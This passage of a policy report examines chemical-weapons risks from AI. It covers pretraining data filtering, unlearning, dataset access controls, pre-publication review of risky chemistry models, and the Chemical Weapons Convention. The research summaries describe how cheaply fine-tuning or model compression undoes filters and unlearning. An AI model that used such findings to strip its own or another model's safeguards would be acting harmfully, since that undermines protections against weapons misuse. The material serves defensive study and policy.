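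Retention rules make no difference for software that runs offline, because the supplier never receives the queries. Users of online services can also move their work offline. In one of Anthropic's conventional weapons cases, the group had already built offline simulation tools by the time the company banned its accounts. After the ban, Anthropic could no longer see the project, which may have continued. If a chemical weapons project moves offline, chemical purchases and laboratory orders may be the only remaining signs of it.

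A company that finds a serious case may not know whom to tell. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information can fail to reach the people who need it when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it. A local police officer may not know whether a list of chemicals is dangerous, and the user may live on another continent. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. This is useful in Canada, but separate deals between companies and countries would leave many gaps. It would be better for each government to name one office for such reports, with chemists who can assess a case quickly and the authority to pass it on to investigators.

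## What do controls on chemical datasets achieve?

Controls on data can still help when a user works offline, because they affect what the software learned before anyone downloaded it.

There are three main controls on chemical datasets. The keeper of a dataset can limit who may obtain it. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the data before training a model, or train the model on everything and then try to make it forget the hazardous part, which researchers call unlearning. Suppose a university has measured the toxicity of several thousand compounds. It can share the results only with laboratories it has approved. If it publishes them, a chatbot's developer can still leave them out of the training data. If the chatbot has already learned them, the developer must try unlearning or train a new model.

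### Why open-weight models need data controls most

Data controls matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its other safeguards, but adding knowledge that the model never acquired is harder than removing its refusals. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, also says that releasing such a model has "no undo button".

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures the gap by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a fixed index of abilities. By this measure, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, according to a Japanese summary on HeadTopics. It had been 64 days behind when it came out, and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

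Other estimates from 2026 are somewhat longer. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated it at about 4.4 months in September.

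None of these estimates is about chemistry. But Raschka's December comparison used Claude Fable 5.1 as the closed model, and Anthropic was not fully confident that the model behind it was below the CB-1 threshold. Anyone can now download a model with a similar overall score. The downloadable model may be worse at chemistry, but people planning safeguards should not count on that.

Running such a model is harder than downloading it. According to Tom's Hardware, one of the largest models needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and the best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the top score. A person with one home computer, unlike a state, is therefore further behind than the headline figures suggest.

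One careful developer also achieves little if another releases an equally capable model without a filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* judges its model's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". This is a reasonable way to assess a single release, but if every developer does the same, all releases will be judged against the least careful one.

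### Filtering the training data

A general-purpose model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. To filter that collection, a developer runs a classifier over the documents, drops those that score above a cutoff, and trains the model from scratch on the rest.

Anthropic tested filtering material on CBRN weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared six methods of recognising harmful documents, then trained pairs of models on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered documents. At the cutoff they chose, accuracy on the weapons questions of the WMDP benchmark fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Performance did not drop significantly on ordinary chemistry and biology, prose, programming or general knowledge. When the team filtered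 too aggressively, performance fell most on ordinary chemistry and biology.

Anthropic describes the result as a 33% reduction, because filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The calculation is fair, but even the unfiltered model scored only about 12% after correcting for guessing, compared with about 8% for the filtered model. Recent open-weight models score far higher on the chemistry questions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise score well.

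The team had no labelled documents, so it tested the classifiers on harmful and harmless examples written by a language model. When it added the classifier that did best on these examples as a second filtering step, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer who tests only the classifier, and not the model trained on the filtered data, could easily miss such a failure.

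Anthropic published one score for all the weapons questions, so it is unclear how much knowledge of chemical weapons the filter removed. It also left open whether further training would restore that knowledge. The research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this at length, but only for biology. In their study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), they trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They first searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The search flagged about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, and the strict filter removed them all. A milder filter used a classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the final phase, and removed 5.0% of that phase's documents instead of 9.4%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

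The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Tests of unrelated abilities showed no decline. The test format matters because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the benchmark's biology questions, more than either of Anthropic's models scored on its weapons questions.

An otherwise harmless article can contain a hazardous paragraph, and dropping the whole article wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to test usefully for dangerous abilities. After token filtering, their largest model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered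 model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. The models became slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not noticeably worse at other sciences.

Rathi and Radford also tested the objection that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with token filtering refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, so it could apparently recognise a subject it had not been trained on. However, the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse some medical questions and answer the rest.

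Some companies already filter their training data. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about filtering. Her team found no leading developer that had said precisely what it removed, how much, and how well the filter worked. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a filter covers chemistry properly or only catches the names of a few well-known agents.

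### Does the effect survive further training?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts, and it costs far less than pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards the team had added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid those later safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This resistance to ordinary fine-tuning is useful in itself, because many legitimate users fine-tune the models they download and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

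Ten thousand steps is not much work. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 if suitable texts were at hand. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biological models. The filter worked, with almost no loss on other proteins, but fine-tuning restored the models' ability with viral proteins for about $80 even in the largest model.

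Money is therefore no real obstacle, but getting good texts might be. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the benchmark and its collections of texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and someone who wanted truly dangerous material would need experts to select it. They had no measurements of how good the material must be, so nobody knows how much protection the difficulty of getting it provides.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering last longer, again using medicine as the stand-in. At regular intervals during pretraining, they trained the model to become worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

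That is a twentyfold improvement, compared with threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work even better at commercial scale. But the largest model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, and an attacker would need only about a ten-thousandth as many. Performance in biology also fell slightly more than with filtering alone.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that leaving data out cannot guarantee resistance to tampering, because two models that give identical answers may relearn a subject at very different speeds, depending partly on how their parameters are arranged. A developer who wants to claim that a filter's effect lasts therefore has to test the model by attacking it, and even a successful test shows only that the model resisted those particular attacks.

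### Making a trained model forget

Retraining a large model from scratch is extremely expensive, so developers would like to remove unwanted knowledge from a finished one. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes several approaches. In one, researchers look for the parameters that encode the knowledge, alter or delete them, and test the result with held-back questions. A common alternative scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text while leaving its processing of other text unchanged.

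Models regain the knowledge too easily after this scrambling, probably because unlearning mostly hides the knowledge and a little training uncovers it again. In the largest models that Rathi and Radford tested, restoring the knowledge took one-thirteenth as much medical text after scrambling as after the best token filter.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) is unusual because it tests unlearning on chemistry questions as well as biology and cybersecurity. It reports that existing methods fail when a model is compressed, which people often do to run it on cheaper hardware. A model could therefore pass its safety test and later lose the safeguard without anyone intending it. The paper offers a method that does better on multiple-choice questions but does not present it as a complete solution.

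Removal might be easier if the developer planned for it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and directed knowledge of each sensitive subject into its own module during training. A developer can switch a module off for the public and on for vetted users. In tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, this worked about as well as training five separate models on filtered data, with a fifth of the training compute. Removal also withstood a small amount of fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

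Nobody seems to have tried this with chemistry. If it worked, a company could publish a model without its toxicology module and offer the complete version only from its own servers. That would be much better for toxicologists than a filter that removes toxicology for every user.

### Why chemistry is a hard case

No published experiment seems to have filtered out chemical weapons material alone and then tested whether further training restores the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) is typical in testing biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry. The biological result may well carry over in part, since the technique would be the same, but there are good reasons to expect less from it in chemistry.

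Deciding what the filter should remove is difficult. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* points out that chemical hazards depend on context, and that even household bleach can be dangerous if mixed or misused. The *Deep Ignorance* filter could start from a list of specialist terms, but an equivalent list for chemistry would include many words that also appear in papers on pesticides, medicines and factory safety. At the OPCW group's September 2025 meeting, the chemist José Medina-Franco described drugs, toxic compounds and potential chemical weapons as belonging to the same part of "chemical space", the range of possible molecules.

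A filter that is too broad can do a lot of damage by removing neighbouring subjects along with its target. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removes biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and its strict comparison filter also drops every article classified as chemistry, medicine, or earth and environment. A filter meant to remove chemical weapons information could have the same effect.

Employers use toxicity data to limit what workers breathe in, doctors use them to treat poisoning, and regulators use them to decide which pollutants to restrict. A model trained without such data might give false answers rather than decline to answer. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, some of the models trained on filtered data answered health questions in fluent sentences that were completely false. A chemistry student who asks such a model whether a reaction gives off harmful fumes might get a confident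 wrong answer, and students are among the people least able to notice the error.

Much of the relevant chemistry is also decades old and in print, so a model can look it up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a short passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, prevented this. However, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can give a model the right passage could also read it without the model. This is a fair point about simple facts, but it is weaker where the reader needs the passage explained or applied to a problem in the laboratory.

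The most serious difficulty is that a model may work out what the developer removed. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) warns that models may still assemble dangerous outputs from the remaining data. There is some evidence of this in biology. When Maiwald and colleagues made their models larger, the filtered models still improved at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins by about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, presumably by applying what they had learned from other proteins.

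Such inference is probably even easier in chemistry. The same rules govern the reactions of harmless and dangerous molecules, and developers design retrosynthesis tools to handle molecules absent from the training data. Removing a few thousand dangerous molecules from a set of millions would barely change the rules a model learns. Filtering should work better on knowledge that does not follow from general rules, such as accounts of the problems that arose in past weapons programmes and how people solved them.

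This suggests that a narrow filter is better than a broad one. Detailed practical accounts of making known chemical weapons have few other uses, so a developer can remove them with little effect on ordinary chemistry. Removing all toxicology would lose a great deal of useful information and might add little protection.

Developers could safely test how much a model can infer about chemicals left out of its training data. They could remove every document about a harmless family of compounds, such as a class of dyes, train the model on the rest, and have chemists check whether it can still propose workable ways to make those compounds. Fine-tuning the model afterwards would show how quickly it can learn what was removed.

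### Who may have the data?

Many toxicity measurements are already public. PubChem, a free database run by the US National Institutes of Health, includes results from tests drug developers use to rule out poisonous candidates. *Large language model-based drug design using BioAssay context* (2025) notes that developers can also use such data to train or guide generative models, which is a risk for this whole class of software. Some large reaction databases charge for access, but this mainly excludes people who can't pay.

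Some datasets used in safety research are more strictly controlled. Researchers have to apply for access to the biological texts that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models. The team published its models but withheld the documents that its filter had removed. This was sensible, because a good filter leaves behind a collection of the most hazardous documents. Any company that filters out chemical weapons material will have such a collection and needs to guard or delete it.

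One of the OPCW group's subgroups discussed asking developers of generative AI to monitor for "dataset abuse" in the long term. It did not say what would count as abuse. Drug companies routinely download toxicity databases, so to detect abuse, whoever maintains the database would have to look at what users do with the data, which it usually cannot see.

Restricting access to toxicity data that are already public would mostly hurt honest users, because copies exist all over the world. Access controls make much more sense for unreleased data.

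A 2026 proposal for biology would grade datasets by hazard, leaving most open and placing strict conditions on the most hazardous. CFG recommends something similar for AI models, with more openness for those whose developers can demonstrate that release is safe. A chemical version would need its own criteria. The grade should depend on how much a model would gain from the data, whether similar data are already public, and how many people need the data for protection. A list of scheduled chemicals would be a poor starting point, because an encyclopaedia paragraph about a scheduled chemical adds almost nothing to what a model can do, while thousands of consistent measurements on related but unlisted chemicals might add a lot.

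Under those criteria, nearly all reaction records, safety data sheets and environmental measurements would stay open. Users of large new datasets on exceptionally poisonous compounds might have to identify themselves and state a purpose. The strictest grade would suit unpublished results from laboratories that study chemical weapons to defend against them. Approved researchers could train models on such data inside the data holder's computer system and take away only results the holder has checked.

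Grades would also help developers decide what to leave out of training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could keep dual-use material in a separate database, accessible to the model only when the user is trusted. A verified toxicologist would then get complete answers even though the model had not been trained on the material.

Assigning the grades is the difficult part. A keeper may underestimate the hazard of a dataset that is dangerous only when combined with another, and a university that wants citations has a reason to choose the lowest grade. Someone outside the project should therefore check the grade before the first release.

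## What can journals, conferences and researchers do before publication?

Researchers who finish risky work have to decide how much of it to publish. The team behind the 2022 toxic-molecule experiment had very little guidance on what to do with its list of 40,000 molecules. According to Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina thought about deleting the list and telling nobody. They decided to speak out because other people could do the same experiment, or might already have done it, and nobody could prepare for a danger they had not heard of. Urbina also saw that publicity could "inspire instead of prevent".

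### What the team published and what it withheld

The paper explained the general idea, gave the number of molecules and the computing time, and reported that known chemical weapons were among the results. It left out the list of new molecules and the details of the method, which only the journal's reviewers saw. Urbina encrypted the list and kept it on a computer with no internet connection.

The authors took advice before they published. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had organised the conference where they first presented the work, and one of its scientists was a co-author. The laboratory also approved the text before submission, according to Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The authors had already censored themselves, and the journal's editor and reviewers then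 cut further details. Publication took five months, and the journal released the paper before telling the authors.

White House staff asked for a briefing in March 2022, after the paper had appeared, and then asked for the list. Ekins refused, as he had refused other scientists. He told Radiolab that chemists would look for the molecules that were easiest to make, and that he did not want to be responsible for the result. His refusal probably made little difference to the government, since its own laboratories could repeat the experiment. But because there were no agreed rules, the head of one small company had to decide who could see the list.

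Opinions of the paper differed. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that the authors were right to stop once they had shown that the threat was real. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who doubted that the experiment showed much about real weapons, found the paper "a little bit too alarmist". Von Csefalvay praised the authors for discussing the ethics of their work but thought they had not shown that there was a problem for regulation or self-regulation to solve. He worried that frightening headlines would lead to rules that hinder research without making anybody safer.

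Von Csefalvay also called the paper "trivial genius", since almost anyone who designs drugs by computer knows that a model built to avoid toxicity can be made to seek it. If he is right, the paper revealed very little, which is a point in favour of publishing it. Yet Ekins and his colleagues had worked in the field for decades and wrote that the idea had never occurred to them, so apparently some specialists who could have worked it out had never tried.

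Ekins now seems less sure about the decision to publish. The paper led to invitations to speak to the Australia Group and at an OPCW workshop, and to a telephone call from the FBI. In his slides, he credits it with increasing discussion of dual use, then asks whether it should have been published at all. The decision looks defensible, because the paper reached officials and companies who could act on it and contained little that was new to experts.

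The decision to generate the list was weaker than the later decision about what to publish. Ekins told Radiolab that the team was running out of time before the conference and that he had not given the idea much thought. The list already existed by the time anyone considered what to publish. His slides recommend weighing benefits and risks before starting, including whether to do the work at all.

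### The ten recommendations of 2023

The same four authors followed up in 2023 with "Preventing AI From Creating Biochemical Threats", in the *Journal of Chemical Information and Modeling*. Ekins lists its ten recommendations:

1. Learn from the Hague Ethical Guidelines.
2. Ask AI ethics institutes and other experts for guidance.
3. Teach more ethics to computing students.
4. Train company scientists to recognise how generative AI could be misused.
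5. Keep a human in the loop.
6. Limit access with a waiting list.
7. Offer models through an application programming interface (API), so that users send requests to the supplier's server and never hold the model.
8. Use federated learning, which trains a shared model without making data holders reveal their data.
9. Disclose the potential for dual use in publications.
10. Regulate software in industry and academia.

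Waiting lists and APIs have been the most widely adopted measures, though mainly for general-purpose models. The paper's example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that initially had a waiting list. The leading developers had commercial reasons to do much of this anyway, so the paper may have had little influence. Ekins suggested to Scientific American that an API could also cap the number of molecules a user generates at once. Drug companies routinely generate thousands, so a supplier would need a higher cap for verified customers.

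Human approval is now common advice for automated laboratories, and the largest AI developers consult chemical weapons specialists. Federated learning seems less useful because, although it keeps the data private, the finished model may be just as capable of designing a poison as one trained on open data.

It is much harder to tell whether computing students and company scientists receive more training than they did in 2023, because nobody seems to track this. Ekins's slide has the line "Self regulation, anyone?" under its list of ten recommendations, nine of which need no new law.

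### What publishers' rules cover

Journals could put the ninth recommendation into practice by requiring authors to disclose dual-use potential. Springer Nature, which publishes the journal that printed the 2022 paper, comes fairly close to this. In its policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the publisher tells authors to be aware of dual-use concerns and to take steps to minimise misuse, and it names chemical threats alongside biological and nuclear ones. The benefit of publishing dangerous information must outweigh the risk. Editors may take expert advice or send a manuscript for a separate peer review of its dual-use risk. They can decline a paper, or correct, retract or remove one already published.

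These are strong powers, but the policy does not mention AI models, and parts of it fit them badly. Where regulations exist, authors must say whether their study counts as dual-use research of concern and name the authority that approved it. A chemist who trains a toxicity model often has no such authority to name. Authors must also describe containment if their material could cause harm outside the laboratory, which makes sense for a virus or a nerve agent but not for a file of model parameters. If the authors have put the model on a public website, removing the paper does not take the model down.

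Springer Nature expects the risks to outweigh the benefits "only very rarely". That is probably true of chemistry as a whole, but it also means that an ordinary editor may have no experience of such cases and may not recognise one.

The American Chemical Society (ACS) recently overhauled its ethical guidelines. ACS Publications' announcement, *ACS Refreshes Its Guidelines to the Ethical Publication of Chemical Research*, lists the main subjects, including data integrity, authorship, peer review, citation and the disclosure of AI use. It does not list dual use. The full guidelines may still cover misuse, but the omission suggests that the publisher is more focused on other subjects.

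The Royal Society of Chemistry (RSC) in Britain also has a rule on AI. Authors must disclose any use of AI tools in producing a manuscript, even for correcting the language, according to Enago's summary, *Royal Society Of Chemistry AI Guidelines* (2026). The RSC's *Author responsibilities* introduces its guidance as covering authors' conduct, conflicts of interest, and human and animal welfare.

A rule requiring disclosure of AI use in a manuscript protects readers from invented data and careless text, but it doesn't address research whose result is an AI model. A team could write a paper without AI, comply with the rule, and still publish a model that designs nerve agents.

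In 2003, the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals agreed that authors should modify a paper, or journals should not publish it, if the potential harm outweighs the benefit to society. They were thinking mostly of biology and bioterrorism. The principle applies equally to chemistry, although each editor must judge what the harm would be.

ChemRxiv, a preprint server that the ACS and the RSC run with other chemical societies, posts papers before peer review. Staff check submissions first, but a quick check is a poor substitute for a specialist's assessment. The societies also own many of the leading chemistry journals, so they could adopt one dual-use rule for the server and the journals. If a journal rejected a manuscript for security reasons, the author could not then post it on ChemRxiv.

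### The safeguards question at NeurIPS

Many new chemistry models appear first at machine learning conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to complete a checklist with each paper. They must state whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. The examples given are pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors can answer yes, no or, if the paper poses no such risk, not applicable. NeurIPS suggests usage rules, restricted access and safety filters, but acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide.

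Several chemistry papers from 2025 and 2026, including one on retrosynthesis, answered that the question did not apply. These examples alone cannot show how chemists usually respond.

For many chemistry papers the answer is reasonable, because the question concerns only a high risk of misuse. A model that predicts how well a medicine dissolves gives an attacker almost no help. Even a new retrosynthesis tool may add little if it mostly returns published routes, as the public tools that the OPCW group reviewed do.

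But "not applicable" is a strong claim about a tool that will plan a synthesis for whatever molecule the user enters. The authors may well have good reasons to think the risk is low. If they explained those reasons in a sentence, a reviewer could check them, for instance by comparing the tool's performance on difficult molecules with that of existing software.

The checklist makes it hard for authors to report a small but real risk when they have added no safeguards. They must choose between "no", which looks careless, and "not applicable", which denies the risk but attracts less attention. It would be better to ask chemistry authors whether their model can design highly toxic molecules or plan difficult syntheses better than tools that are already public, and how they know, which most could answer in a minute.

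Between 2017 and 2019, several life-science journals piloted a similar measure, a reporting framework that asked authors to disclose oversight of dual-use research in a free-text box. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh et al., 2026) criticises the framework for not recording how authors had assessed the risk, and for leaving the whole burden to authors at the time of publication. The NeurIPS question has both weaknesses, since authors answer it only after they have trained the model.

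### Do preprints make journal review pointless?

Authors can avoid all of these rules by posting a preprint, so critics reasonably ask what journal review can achieve. To see how much sensitive material reaches the biology preprint server bioRxiv, Sharma and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 of its papers for terms linked to dual-use research, which narrowed the set to 2,361. They then had a language model score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, and flagged any paper that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

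The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, a high share because the keyword search had already picked out the likeliest ones. If the other 1,361 were similar, there would be about 550 flagged papers among all 52,713, or roughly 1%. That is about one per working day over the two years of the study, few enough for a server to have a specialist read them all.

The scores are unreliable. When a different language model scored the same 1,000 papers, the average fell from 1.16 to 0.19. Sharma and colleagues also had each model score every paper three times and measured how well the runs agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the model that did the flagging, none of the 17 criteria reached 0.8, the usual standard for reliable conclusions. Agreement was lowest on the two criteria that a chemistry server would need most, synthesis routes (0.33) and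 details of weaponisation (0.40).

Human experts also did not check the scores on a large scale, so it is unclear how many of the 232 papers would worry a biosecurity specialist. The study covered only titles and abstracts, whereas the important details are usually in the methods or the code. The approach is promising as an inexpensive first filter, but rejecting a paper because of its score would be indefensible.

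Chemistry would also need different search terms. A filter that searched for the names of chemical weapons would flag papers on detectors and antidotes, but could miss a paper on a powerful new design model that mentions no poisons. It would make more sense to search for papers that release a model or dataset and then assess what it can do. Any server that runs such a filter should keep the results private, because a list of the most worrying papers would save an attacker time searching for them.

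Preprints weaken journal review, but servers can carry out their own checks. No publisher controls personal websites or code repositories, so only researchers, or their universities and funders, can act before a model appears there. Funders have so far concentrated on biology. The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, sets out safeguards for biological and biomedical research. A chemist building a generative model of pesticides would fall outside that description, although UKRI could easily ask for the same assessment.

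### Who can judge a risky paper?

Reviewers know the science but rarely know much about weapons. The 2022 paper's two reviewers, a specialist in computer-aided drug design and a researcher in the ethics of AI, were sensible choices, but the authors got their security advice from Spiez Laboratory. They had that contact only because the laboratory had invited them to a conference, and most chemists have nobody similar to consult.

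Referral to outside experts is the obvious remedy, and Springer Nature's policy already allows it, but it works only if someone recognises that a paper needs it. Editors could use a few triggers, such as a model that rewards toxicity, a new dataset on exceptionally poisonous compounds, or software that plans syntheses much better than existing tools. Publishers could share a small panel of chemical weapons specialists, since no single journal would have enough cases to need its own panel. ACS Publications' *Publishing Integrity* describes an office that oversees ethics policy for all ACS journals, and a similar office would be a natural place to keep the list of specialists.

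Machine learning conferences have a harder task, because they review thousands of papers to a fixed deadline. NeurIPS reviewers can flag a paper for a separate ethics review. But a general ethicist may not be able to tell a routine toxicity model from a worrying one, so the conference would need a few chemists on call.

Referral can also fail after the experts have done their work. In late 2011, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of two studies in which researchers made bird flu spread between ferrets. A World Health Organization meeting then found no quick way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. The board changed its advice after reviewing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012 with the details included. The experts could recommend withholding information, but nobody had arranged who would keep it or decide on requests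 for access. Ekins faced the same problem ten years later when the White House asked for his list.

In 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, held a workshop on publishing computational work on biological agents. The topic is relevant to chemistry because a computer model may itself need review, even if nobody has handled a dangerous substance. Existing American rules for biology start from lists of agents and pathogens, and Sharma and colleagues point out that AI outputs such as new protein designs can fall outside them. A review system for chemistry based on the scheduled chemicals would have the same gap.

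Chemists can copy the biologists' questions more easily than their rules. Editors in both fields need to know what a model enables people to do, how much of that was already possible, and which parts of the work readers need. In slides the National Academies put online, Ekins calls for oversight of computational research that could produce dual-use models, especially for designing biological or chemical agents and other toxins. He also asks whether someone might use AI restrictions in a broader attack on science. That risk is a good reason to keep the triggers for oversight narrow and give authors a right of appeal.

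### Withholding details without losing the benefits

Even when secrecy about methods is justified, it prevents other chemists from checking results. Replication is a particular problem for AI models, whose performance may depend on small choices in training. ACS Publications' *Investing in Integrity* says that the ACS requires full methodological details for this reason, so an author who withheld the crucial step for security would apparently need an exception.

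Restricting publication also hurts people who develop detectors and antidotes or decide which chemicals to control, because they need to know what new software can do. Springer Nature acknowledges in its policy the widespread view that openness helps society notice threats and defend against them. For example, officials learned about the problem by reading the 2022 paper.

Staged release is the most practical reply to both objections. Suppose a university team has trained a retrosynthesis tool that finds good new routes to difficult molecules. The team first publishes an outline of the method, with results for harmless molecules such as medicines and dyes. Reviewers get confidential access and test the tool. Other chemists can then use it through an API that screens requests, while researchers who want to examine the model apply for a copy. After a year, the team reviews how people have used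 the tool and what other software can now do, then decides whether to release more.

A second laboratory with full access could repeat the main tests and publish whether it got the same results. Most readers would have to trust that laboratory, which is worse than checking for themselves but much better than trusting only the authors. The usual promise of data "on request" is not enough, because busy authors must then decide alone whether a stranger is trustworthy.

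Open peer review also needs care. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Processes and policies*, some of its journals let authors publish the reviewers' comments and the editor's decision letter for every version of a paper. If a reviewer has asked the authors to remove a dangerous passage, the published comments may reveal exactly what it said. Whenever a paper has gone through a security review, editors should check these files before publishing them or keep them confidential.

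Most chemistry papers don't need any of this. A system that sent every toxicity study to a security panel would delay work on safer pesticides and medicines, and reviewers would soon stop taking the referrals seriously. Von Csefalvay would then be right to worry about rules that only get in the way of science.

### Codes of ethics and training

All the measures above depend on researchers noticing risks, which professional codes are meant to help them do. The 2015 Hague Ethical Guidelines, which the OPCW supported, start from the principle that chemistry should benefit people and protect the environment. Under them, chemists should learn and teach about misuse, protect chemicals, equipment and facilities against theft and diversion, and take responsibility for the people they supervise. The ACS led the development of the Global Chemists' Code of Ethics, which builds on the guidelines with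 more practical advice on research, publication, safety and security.

Both codes predate today's AI models. The general duty to prevent misuse extends to trained models, but a reader could miss this because a model is not a chemical, a piece of equipment or a facility in the usual sense. A short note with examples from AI would be enough to make this clear.

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets the rules for naming chemicals, added eight principles of its own in 2026. *Responsible chemistry for a changing world* (Garcia-Martinez, Mahaffy and colleagues, 2026) presents them with suggested actions and discussion questions for laboratories, companies and classrooms. Under one principle, responsible innovation may mean deciding not to pursue or commercialise a line of research if the foreseeable harm outweighs the benefit. This is close to the question Ekins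 now thinks researchers should ask before they start.

Other principles conflict with this by calling for chemists to share data and tools and make research outputs open. As an example of a culture of safety and security, Garcia-Martinez and colleagues suggest that laboratories share information about chemical hazards on open platforms. This is good advice for protecting workers, but the same information can be used to train a model to predict which molecules are poisonous. The eight principles do not settle such conflicts, so someone with a new toxicity model could cite them to justify either releasing or withholding it.

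There is little evidence that codes change conduct. The group that drafted the Hague guidelines collected more than 1,000 pages of existing codes and concluded that these were not very visible to the outside world. The 2022 experiment is a discouraging example. The Hague guidelines had existed for about five years when the company received its invitation. Its scientists had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but they still wrote that they had been naive about misuse and that nobody trains people in their field to consider it.

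The authors took this as an argument for more training. Evans (2022), in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, thinks that good intentions and better training are not enough. He thinks whether researchers ask about misuse depends as much on institutional culture, economics and politics as on the science. A student who has taken an ethics course may still keep quiet if the supervisor wants to publish before a rival.

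Evans seems right that training works poorly on its own, but unlike rules, it can reach people before they choose a project, when changing course is easy. It may also help prevent accidents, since the OPCW group warns that misuse can result from a lack of awareness or from relying too much on a program's output. Training would probably do the most good if the institution also gave people a reason to apply what they learned, for example by having every team that builds a chemistry model discuss misuse with someone outside the project before training the model.

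No published study seems to have tested whether the Hague guidelines, the Global Chemists' Code or any course based on them changes what chemists do. IUPAC consulted widely on its principles but ran no formal survey, and it has started a second project to evaluate them. A useful trial would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give trained and untrained chemists the same project proposals, a few with a hidden misuse problem, and count how many of the problems each group notices. They could repeat the test a year later and check whether the trained chemists had since raised any concerns about real projects.

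## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention require, and what can its organisation do?

Unlike professional codes, the CWC is legally binding on its member states. Its text, finished in 1992, does not mention AI, but its bans are broad enough to cover a weapon designed with an AI model. However, these bans affect developers and publishers only through national law.

### What member states have promised

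Under Article I, each member state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations to use them. It also undertakes not to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids, according to *CWC Treaty* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. "Anyone" includes other governments, terrorist groups and individuals.

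Article II contains the definitions, including the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or method of production. A molecule designed by software therefore has the same legal status as any other. The definition of a chemical weapon covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices for releasing them, and equipment specifically designed for direct use with such munitions, but not molecule-design models.

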